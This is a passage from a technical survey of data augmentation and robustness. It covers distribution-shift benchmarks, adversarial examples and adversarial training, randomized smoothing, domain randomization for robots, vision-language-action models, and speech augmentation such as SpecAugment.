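Suppose an ordinary model scores 76% on the old set and 63% on the new one, exactly as the line predicts. Retraining it with a new kind of augmentation raises the scores to 78% and 65.5%, a gain of 2.5 points on the new photographs. If the line predicts 65.3% for an ordinary model that scores 78% on the old set, the retrained model's effective robustness is only 0.2 points. The other 2.3 points came from better accuracy in general, and a larger ordinary network that scored 78% on the old set would have gained them too.

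A technique can put a model above the line while making it less accurate on both test sets, for example by lowering its accuracy to 70% on the old set and 60% on the new one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy on the new set, which they call relative robustness. They consider a technique useful only if it improves both relative robustness and the model's position relative to the line.

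Very few techniques passed this test. Most models trained with special augmentation stayed close to the line on ImageNetV2 and on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and places. Robustness to blur and brightness changes predicted robustness on new datasets better than robustness to most other corruptions did, but training on blurred or brightened images gave models no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. Only training on much more data helped across several datasets, but not reliably. In the best case it narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

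The one clear exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. DeepAugment gives training images strange colours and textures, which are just what distinguish a painting of a dog from a photograph of one.

### DomainBed

Another approach is to train on several datasets at once, using an algorithm that looks for what they have in common. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with plain training, which pools all the images. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven collections, each with images from several sources. One collection, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. They trained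 45,900 networks, each on all but one of a collection's sources, and tested each network on the source left out.

Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, while the specialised algorithms averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Plain training also beat the best published result on each of four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked. They suspect that a larger network, careful tuning and strong augmentation explain its performance. For photographs and drawings, they augmented the data with random resized crops, mirroring, colour changes and conversion of one image in ten to greyscale.

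The study found that algorithms designed to generalize to new datasets barely improved on good ordinary training. All nine methods used the same augmentation, so the study doesn't show how much augmentation contributed. Ordinary training reached only 47.2% accuracy on photographs of wild animals taken by cameras in new locations. Changing a photograph's colours can imitate a different time of day, but it leaves the same trees behind the animal.

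Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal". If an engineer happens to choose perturbations that cancel the misleading features, they write, accuracy on new sources should improve. They therefore used no augmentation on two artificial digit datasets. In one, the sources differ only in how far the digits are rotated, so anyone who knew this could have covered the difference in advance by training on rotated digits.

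### What changes between the sources

The medical results are probably better because the differences between hospitals are easier to simulate. Laboratories that stain the same tissue get different amounts of two dyes, and a program can vary those amounts without changing the diagnosis. Stretching or recolouring a photograph can't imitate the differences between photo collections, which include the choice of objects, where they were and where the photographer stood. *AADG* (2022), a study of retinal images, also notes that ordinary image transformations have worked well across medical datasets, in contrast to natural photographs.

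This explanation also fits the exceptions. Changing colours and textures helped with drawings and paintings, where colour and texture are the main difference. SynthSeg worked on almost any contrast but needed real label maps to handle shrunken brains. The ditch that misled ALVINN stayed on the same side of the road in every shifted copy.

Differences in experimental setup explain some of the contrast. The medical baselines were weak, with only random crops in one case and rotations and mirroring in another, while many photographic baselines already included strong crops and colour changes. A new perturbation improves a weak baseline more than a strong one. The medical studies also report plain accuracy on new sources, without a fitted line like that of Taori and colleagues to separate robustness from a general gain in accuracy. But a general gain can't account for improvements this large.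 In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the nine perturbations raised the score on held-out scans from the training datasets from 89.1% to 91.6%, and the score on other datasets from 49.8% to 80.0%, so testing only on the held-out scans would have missed most of the improvement.

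## Do random perturbations protect against deliberately chosen ones?

Training on random perturbations protects a network only slightly against deliberate attacks, unless the perturbations are much larger than the attacks. The most effective defence is to train on the attacks themselves, which means augmenting the data with the most damaging perturbations a program can find.

### Many small changes that add up

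Suppose a linear classifier labels colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 3,072 input values between 0 and 1. It computes a score $w \cdot x$ and answers "cup" if the score is positive and "bowl" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cup has a score of 0.5.

Now change every input value by 8 steps out of 255. If coin flips decide which values go up and which go down, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by

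$$0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.017$$

An attacker who knows the weights lowers the values with positive weights and raises the others. Every change then pushes the score down, and it falls by

$$0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96$$

The new score is −0.46, so the classifier outputs "bowl". Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, but the attacker's has 55 times the effect on the score. With weights of equal size, this ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it rises to 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a general rule that changing each value by $2|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_1$ is enough to reverse the score exactly, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In this example, the required change is about 8.3 steps.

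*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why attacks work. The argument also explains why training on noise of the same size barely helps. By Bishop's formula, noise increases a squared-error loss by the noise variance times the squared slope, which is about $0.017^2 \approx 0.0003$ in this example. Such a small penalty does little to shrink the weights that let an attacker move the score by 0.96.

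Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, with an attack that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

| Training | Error on attacked digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Each pixel randomly raised or lowered by the full amount | 86.2% |
| Each pixel changed by a random amount up to the limit | 90.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

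Stronger noise does help somewhat. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that failures in random noise and failures under attack have the same cause. They measured the size of a change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. Suppose a linear classifier gets a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image wrong, under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The nearest error is then at a distance of

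$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a 32 by 32 colour image is much further away, at $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 5.54$. A classifier can therefore handle 99% of random changes of length 5.54 and still fail on a chosen change 24 times shorter.

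The error rate in the same noise would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million to move the nearest error out to a distance of 0.5, a common limit in tests. Training on noise leaves the error rate far higher. One of the group's CIFAR-10 networks, trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Neural networks aren't linear, but for most test images the nearest error Ford and colleagues could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. Training on noise increased this distance on average, and adversarial training increased it more.

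The mathematical proof covers less than these experiments. For any classifier, it guarantees that at least half of the noisy images have an error within the distance $d$, but it guarantees nothing about the clean image. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, since it resisted small attacks better but did no better in noise. The link also doesn't extend to every corruption. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks worse in fog and at low contrast.

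*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between an image and its attacked version often crosses many separate linear pieces of the network. This rules out the simplest form of the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who had assumed that the network behaves linearly between the two images. Many small pieces can still form a nearly flat surface, however, which would fit the distances that Ford and colleagues measured.

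### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used noise to obtain a guarantee. Their method has two steps:

1. Train a network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. To classify a new image, make many copies with the same kind of noise, classify each one, and answer with the most common class.

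If the network puts a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies in the most common class and a share $p_B$ in the runner-up, no change to the image shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result of the vote. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

The proof shows that, given these shares, the easiest network to attack is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of the attack. With two classes, the radius therefore equals the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula. If the error rate is 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, a linear classifier has its nearest error 0.23 away, and no attack shorter than 0.23 can change the vote for any network.

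The guarantee holds however the network was trained, but it is useful only if the network classifies noisy images correctly. For a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius in the example. An ordinary network has never trained on images this noisy, so training on the same noise is an essential part of the method.

The guarantees on ImageNet are for fairly small changes:

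| Radius | $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images | Correct, with a guarantee at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A change of length 1 could alter 1,000 input values by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it would alter each by less than one step.

A program cannot compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Classifying an image by a vote over 100 copies, without calculating a radius, took 0.15 seconds. Even when the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the estimate limits the radius to just under $4\sigma$.

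### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over random perturbations. Adversarial training replaces that average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$. For each example, the program searches for a change $\delta$ within this limit that makes the loss as large as possible, then trains the network on the changed example with its original label. The worst change depends on the network's parameters, so the program must repeat the search each time it uses the example.

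Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the maximum with a single step in a direction that raises the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took several smaller steps from a random starting point. They found that networks trained on single-step attacks with a large $\epsilon$ resisted the narrow set of changes that one step produces, but had no resistance to a longer search. The 17.9% error on MNIST is probably too low, because that test also used a single-step attack.

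Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under their strongest attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Adversarial training also needed larger networks. Some small networks that worked with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained adversarially.

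The search adds a lot of computation to training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Researchers are still trying to make training work with a single-step search. *SORA* (2026) reports better results than other fast methods, but on a 100-class version of ImageNet its network's accuracy was only 57.3% on clean images and 18.6% under attack.

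The loss of clean accuracy has also persisted. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. Where an ordinary model of exactly the same design had a published score, the robust models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are approximate because they include models from as early as 2018 and the ordinary scores come from other groups' training recipes.

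### Ordinary augmentation within adversarial training

Adversarial training causes severe overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Three groups reported in 2020 that no augmentation beyond random cropping helped. Stopping training early worked just as well.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation did help when they combined it with weight averaging. After each training step, the program updates a running average of the parameters,

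$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta,$$

and the engineer uses $\theta'$ as the final network. These are accuracies on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with the same 8-step limit:

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | About 52.5% | 57.5% |

Random crops alone added more than 11 points without weight averaging, so augmentation was already helping. The earlier groups had found only that adding more augmentation gave no further benefit. CutMix prevented the late fall in accuracy, but it raised the peak only when Rebuffi's group averaged the weights.

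Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing parameter averaging to a vote between versions of the network from different points in training. A vote helps most when the versions are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, three versions had about the same accuracy, but on average each made 888 errors in 10,000 that neither of the others made. With crops alone, the later versions were worse, so including them helped less.

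With a larger network, CutMix raised accuracy under attack from 57.2% to 60.1%, and clean accuracy rose as well. Mixup helped much less, possibly because blending two images destroys fine detail the network needs.

### Generated images and the current records

The next large gains came from also training on generated images, which the program attacks in the same way as real ones. By 2023, a network with the same design as Rebuffi and colleagues' larger one had reached 70.7% this way.

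Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in a vision transformer's training data in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They had 50 million generated images and the usual 50,000 real ones.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
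| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training on generated images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture. The gain is probably larger than it would be for a convolutional network, because vision transformers overfit easily on small datasets. With a larger model and longer training, Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks and 95.76% on clean images.

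The best RobustBench scores that Bunzel lists in July 2026 are only slightly higher for CIFAR-10:

| Benchmark | Largest change per input value | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three come from MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training, and the leaderboard had no newer models. These scores show only that one standard set of attacks failed, whereas randomised smoothing provides guarantees. The attacks are also larger, since changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4 steps gives a length of about 6.

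Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million generated images, and it reached 74% accuracy under attack. From smaller runs, they predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but a small test with people also gave a figure near 90%. In about a tenth of the attacked images, the original label no longer described the picture well. A limit of 8 steps therefore does not always preserve the label on images this small, and some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers.

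### Larger training sets without adversarial training

Adding more ordinary data gives much smaller gains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. In the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in data lowered this rate by 3.2 percentage points, so the rate fell from about 36% with the smallest dataset to 23% with the largest. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the two figures partly measure the same improvement.

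Most of the alterations that Zimmerli and colleagues call attacks were fixed or random changes, such as coloured masks, noise, blur and pasted objects. None used a model's parameters to search for the worst change, so the results are mainly about average-case robustness. The ResNet-50 networks they trained on images with geometric masks were also robust to masks of other shapes, but not to masks in new colours.

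## Can random variation in a simulator prepare a robot for the real world?

Robots trained only in randomly varied simulators have flown down corridors, grasped objects and turned a Rubik's cube in one hand, though they usually did worse than in simulation. Engineers use simulators because a network that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts, which would take too long on a real robot and could break it. But simulators get friction, motor delays and the look of surfaces slightly wrong, and a network can come to depend on those errors. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and the real world the reality gap.

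Domain randomization tries to close the gap by varying the simulator so widely that the real world falls somewhere within the variation. For each training run, a program draws new settings $\mu$, such as textures, lighting, camera position, masses, friction and delays. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the highest average reward,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim Q}\big[\text{reward}(\theta, \mu)\big]$$

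Randomizing a simulator has the same form as ordinary augmentation, except that $Q$ now covers whole simulated worlds. ALVINN's program shifted real road images and SynthSeg generated brain scans from real label maps, but in a simulator all the training data can be artificial. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that use software tools.

### A drone and a table of wooden shapes

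In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a network to fly a drone indoors using one ordinary camera. They built simulated corridors with random wall textures, lamps and furniture, and trained the network on nine of them. The network scored 1,681 possible directions in each image by how well the drone would stay clear of obstacles, and the drone flew in the highest-scoring direction.

In one university building, the real drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, or one every 27 metres. In a second building, with narrower corridors and stronger air currents, it flew 55 metres with four collisions. It flew up part of a staircase, although the simulator had no stairs. It also crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor.

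Sadeghi and Levine tested whether the random scenes mattered by having several networks mark the obstacle-free parts of 620 real photographs that had depth measurements. The network trained on random textures and lighting outperformed those trained on fixed ones. It also outperformed a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the buildings in the photographs. The scan covered only that building, so the second network may have done worse because its training data lacked variety, not because the scan was realistic.

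Although the paper's title describes flight "without a single real image", its network had first trained on ImageNet photographs, according to Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Their own work showed that this pretraining was unnecessary. They trained networks to find simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. Every surface in the simulator had a random colour, a gradient or a checked pattern, so the scenes looked nothing like a real laboratory. They also varied the lights, the camera position and the number of other objects on the table.

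On 480 real webcam images, the average error was about 1.0 cm for an object on its own, 1.2 cm among other objects and 1.6 cm when something partly hid it. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the networks had still overfitted to the simulator.

The group then trained networks on 20,000 images each, leaving out one kind of variation at a time. The table gives their average errors on real images.

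| Training | Object alone | Among other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full variation | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No image noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No other objects on the table | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

Errors also rose sharply when the simulator had fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. The real camera stayed in one place, and the simulated one moved only a few centimetres around roughly that position, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger camera movements.

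### Varying the physics

A robot that pushes or holds an object also needs to cope with unfamiliar physics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction and the time between actions. Some ranges were very wide. Joint damping, for example, varied from 0.2 to 20 times its default value.

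| Network | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, fixed physics | 51% | 0% of 10 attempts |
| No memory, random physics | 83% | 67% of 12 |
| With memory, random physics | 91% | 89% of 28 |

The simulation column measures success under random physics, which explains the low score in the first row. The network with memory did just as well on the real robot when the researchers changed how the puck slid by sticking a packet of crisps under it.

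Varying the time between actions and adding sensor noise mattered more than varying the arm's mass. Success on the real robot fell from 89% to 29% when training used a fixed time between actions and to 25% without sensor noise, but only to 64% with fixed masses for the arm. In Tobin's experiments, image noise made almost no difference, so the useful kinds of variation depend on the task.

### OpenAI's robot hand

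In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn a block to one random orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 orientations. The simulator varied the block's size by up to 5%, friction by up to 30% and masses by up to 50%. It also imitated effects that the physics program left out, such as motor delays, slack in the gears and small random pushes.

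The researchers trained networks with different kinds of variation and gave each ten trials on the real hand. With everything varied, the median was 13 successes in a row. It fell to 2 without random physics, to 2 without the delays and other added effects, and to 0 with no variation. The network trained with all the variation had a median of 50 in simulation, so a large gap remained between simulation and the real hand.

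The ranges for this hand had taken a lot of manual tuning. When OpenAI tested the same network again a year later, its median had dropped from 13 to 2, presumably because the robot and its setup had changed. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the manual tuning with automatic domain randomization:

1. Start with a single value for each setting, based on measurements of the real robot.
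2. Pick one setting, such as friction, and hold it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the other settings at random.
3. Run the network and record how many successes it has.
4. After enough runs at that end, take the average. If it reaches an upper threshold, widen the range there by one step. If it falls to a lower threshold, narrow the range.

Training therefore gets harder only when the network performs well enough. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. On the block task, after two weeks of training each, the network with manual ranges had a median of 1 and the network with automatic ranges had a median of 11.5. A network trained on a larger scale for much longer reached a median of 42.

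For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out which moves to make, and the network only had to carry them out. Every trial used the same scramble, which took 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 turns of the whole cube, or 43 steps. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up.

| Training ranges | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average steps | At least half the scramble | Whole scramble |
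|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

On its website, OpenAI wrote that the robot solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles. The 60% is the share of trials that got through half of the hardest scramble, which is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns. Both figures depend on the sensors inside the cube. With ten trials per network, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88% for the first figure and from 3% to 56% for the second.

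Small samples are common in this field. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, graded one main claim from each of 185 papers on reusing data, models or skills in robots. They found only 15 that both isolated the cause of the improvement and reported how much results varied, and they found no independent replications.

### The cost of wide ranges

The main objection to domain randomization is that a network trained on many simulated worlds may be too cautious in the real one. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a target one metre away with a single push. A puck that leaves the gripper at speed $v$ slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is now the friction and $g$ is gravity. The right speed is 1.4 metres per second if the friction is 0.1, and 2.8 if it is 0.4. A network with no information about the friction might output 2.1, and the puck would stop after 2.25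 metres at the lower friction or 0.56 metres at the higher. A more cautious network would keep the gripper against the puck and push it slowly all the way, which works on any surface but takes longer.

He and Xu note that some methods deliberately produce this caution by training on the worst simulated worlds or adding an opponent that pushes the robot off balance. They think this is worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but that otherwise it reduces performance needlessly.

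Wide ranges also make training slower. The block task took about 3 years of simulated experience without variation and about 100 years with it. Akkaya and colleagues found that training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and that widening the ranges gradually gave good results much sooner. Their cube network still needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Faster simulators have since cut training time for some tasks. He and Xu report that by 2022, researchers could train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of copies at once.

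Fitting the ranges to real data can keep them from being needlessly wide. He and Xu describe SimOpt, which adjusts the ranges until simulated movements match recorded ones, and BayRn, which chooses ranges according to how well the trained robot performs in reality. A little real data can also help after training in simulation. One grasping system, which converted varied images into a standard simulated view, succeeded in 70% of real grasps with no real training data and 91% after training on 5,000 real grasps. The 91% success rate was about the same as that of a system trained on 580,000 real grasps.

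The other approach is to let the network infer the physics as it acts. A network with memory could give the puck a short push, see how far it slides, and choose the next push accordingly. This would explain why memory raised the median number of successes on OpenAI's robot hand from 3.5 to 13.

Akkaya and colleagues found more direct evidence in simulation. The cube network took about 5.6 seconds for its first turn of the whole cube and about 4 seconds with practice. When they erased its memory partway through, it slowed down again and then recovered. A second network could predict from that memory whether the cube was larger than average, with over 80% accuracy, although nobody had trained the first network to store this. Rapid motor adaptation, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, trains a separate part of the network to estimate such properties from recent movements, and the robot adjusts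 within a fraction of a second.

Neither approach helps much if the simulator leaves out something important. He and Xu report that randomly varying the physics was not enough for an early four-legged robot, whose designers first had to simulate its motors more accurately. Cloth is harder still, and a robot trained with randomly varied images and physics succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task but only about 40% of the time at folding cloth diagonally.

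### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of these models are first trained on images and text from the web, and then on recordings of robots at work. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models on simulated tasks, such as picking up a tin of soup, while changing one aspect of the scene at a time. They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts in altered scenes.

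| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after training on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 95.3% | 97.6% | Not reported |
| Camera position | 13.8% | 10.4% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 38.7% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 70.5% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 76.8% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
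| Image noise | 79.0% | 49.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout of objects | 68.9% | 69.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All changes | 53.6% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The extra training recovered about two fifths of the overall loss. It recovered nearly nine tenths of the loss from moving the camera, but only about a ninth of the loss from changing the starting pose. This is likely because the same movements still work when only the camera moves, while a new starting pose requires new ones.

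The same program made the altered scenes for training and for testing, so these gains may not carry over to other kinds of change. The comparison also lacks a model trained on 20,000 extra recordings of unaltered scenes, which would show how much of the gain came from more data alone.

The fairly good scores for changed wording are misleading. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The instruction had been unnecessary in training because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. Training on reworded instructions would not fix this, because the right action stays the same. The model needs examples that pair the same scene with different instructions and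 the correct movements for each.

Camera position was still a problem in 2026. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that uses a separate planner to interpret instructions. On the same benchmark, changes in lighting, background or image noise lowered the model's success rate by less than two points, and rewording the instructions didn't lower it. But moving the camera cut it from 88.6% to 9.8%. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) attributes this weakness to overfitting to the camera positions in the training data.

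A camera on the robot's wrist can hide a model's sensitivity to the main camera's position, because the wrist view stays the same when the main camera moves. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore treats the wrist view as a possible shortcut and blocks it in training and testing. The method trains the model on pairs of images that show the same moment from different positions, so that it learns to make the same movement for both. The tests include a real robot with its camera in a position absent from the training recordings.

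## Does the method work for speech and language models?

Augmentation works very well for speech, because a program can change a recording's speed or background without changing the words. Written text is harder to perturb without changing its meaning, but some perturbations also help language models.

### Noise, echo and speed

People speak to machines from a distance and in noisy rooms, while many training recordings are clean and made close to the microphone. Engineers therefore add background noise and simulated echo to the recordings. To simulate echo, a program uses a room impulse response, which is the sound of a single click as heard at one point in a room. The program replaces every instant of the speech with a scaled copy of that response and adds up the copies. *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech* reports that the best systems in ASpIRE, a challenge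 on recognising distant speech, used augmentation, and that it helped them more than any other technique they used. One team reported a relative improvement of 33%.

Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015), in *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, recommended the even simpler method of adding two copies of every recording, one at 90% of the original speed and one at 110%. Changing the speed also changes the pitch, so each copy sounds like a somewhat different speaker. Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

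| Task | Hours of training speech | Word error rate without speed changes | With speed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin broadcasts | 100 | 17.5% | 17.2% |
| TED talks | 118 | 17.9% | 17.2% |
| Telephone calls | 300 | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Audiobooks | 960 | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Distant speech (ASpIRE) | 5,500 | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The gains are modest, and ASpIRE showed almost none. Ko and colleagues suggest that the simulated echo already in the ASpIRE training data provided enough variation. On the telephone calls, changing the tempo without the pitch gave an error rate of 20.3%, compared with 19.7% for speed changes after equally long training, so changing the pitch also helped. Longer training lowered the error further only with the altered copies. On the Mandarin broadcasts, doubling the training time without them made the network slightly worse.

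### SpecAugment

Most speech recognisers convert sound into a spectrogram, a picture with time running from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and brightness showing the energy at each point. Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, perturbed this picture directly. With their settings for audiobooks, the program does the following:

1. Pick a random point on the horizontal line through the middle of the picture and push it left or right by up to 80 time steps, stretching the speech on one side and squeezing it on the other.
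2. Choose a random width of up to 27 of the 80 frequency channels, and blank out a horizontal band of that width.
3. Choose a random length of up to 100 time steps, and blank out a vertical band of that length. At the common spacing of 10 milliseconds per step, this removes up to a second of speech.

The blanked-out bands are filled with the spectrogram's average value. They work like Cutout's squares in photographs, because the network has to recognise a word from the remaining frequencies or the words around it. A stronger version blanks out two frequency bands and two time bands.

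These are word error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with an easier ("clean") and a harder ("other") test set:

| Augmentation | Smaller network, clean | Smaller network, other | Larger network, clean | Larger network, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.3% | 12.9% |
| One band of each kind | 3.4% | 9.2% | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| Two bands of each kind | 3.4% | 8.3% | 3.2% | 7.7% |

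The stronger version cut the larger network's errors on the harder set by about two fifths. After longer training, that network's error rate was 6.8%, or 5.8% with a separate language model that estimated which words were likely. The previous best was 7.5%.

Most of the improvement came from the blank bands. In a test on the smaller network, the error on the harder set was 10.0% with stretching and one band of each kind. It rose to 11.0% without the frequency band, 10.9% without the time band, and 10.1% without the stretching, which is also the slowest step.

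Park and colleagues found that the augmentation turned overfitting into underfitting, where the networks no longer fitted even the unaltered training recordings very well. A bigger network and longer training then helped more than before, as they do with strong augmentation for images. A follow-up, *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019), found that the method also gave larger gains on large speech datasets than older, more complicated kinds of augmentation did.

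### Whisper

OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts from the internet. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) wrote that they used no augmentation because overfitting was not a large concern with only two to three passes through the data. They relied instead on the variety of speakers, rooms and microphones in the recordings.

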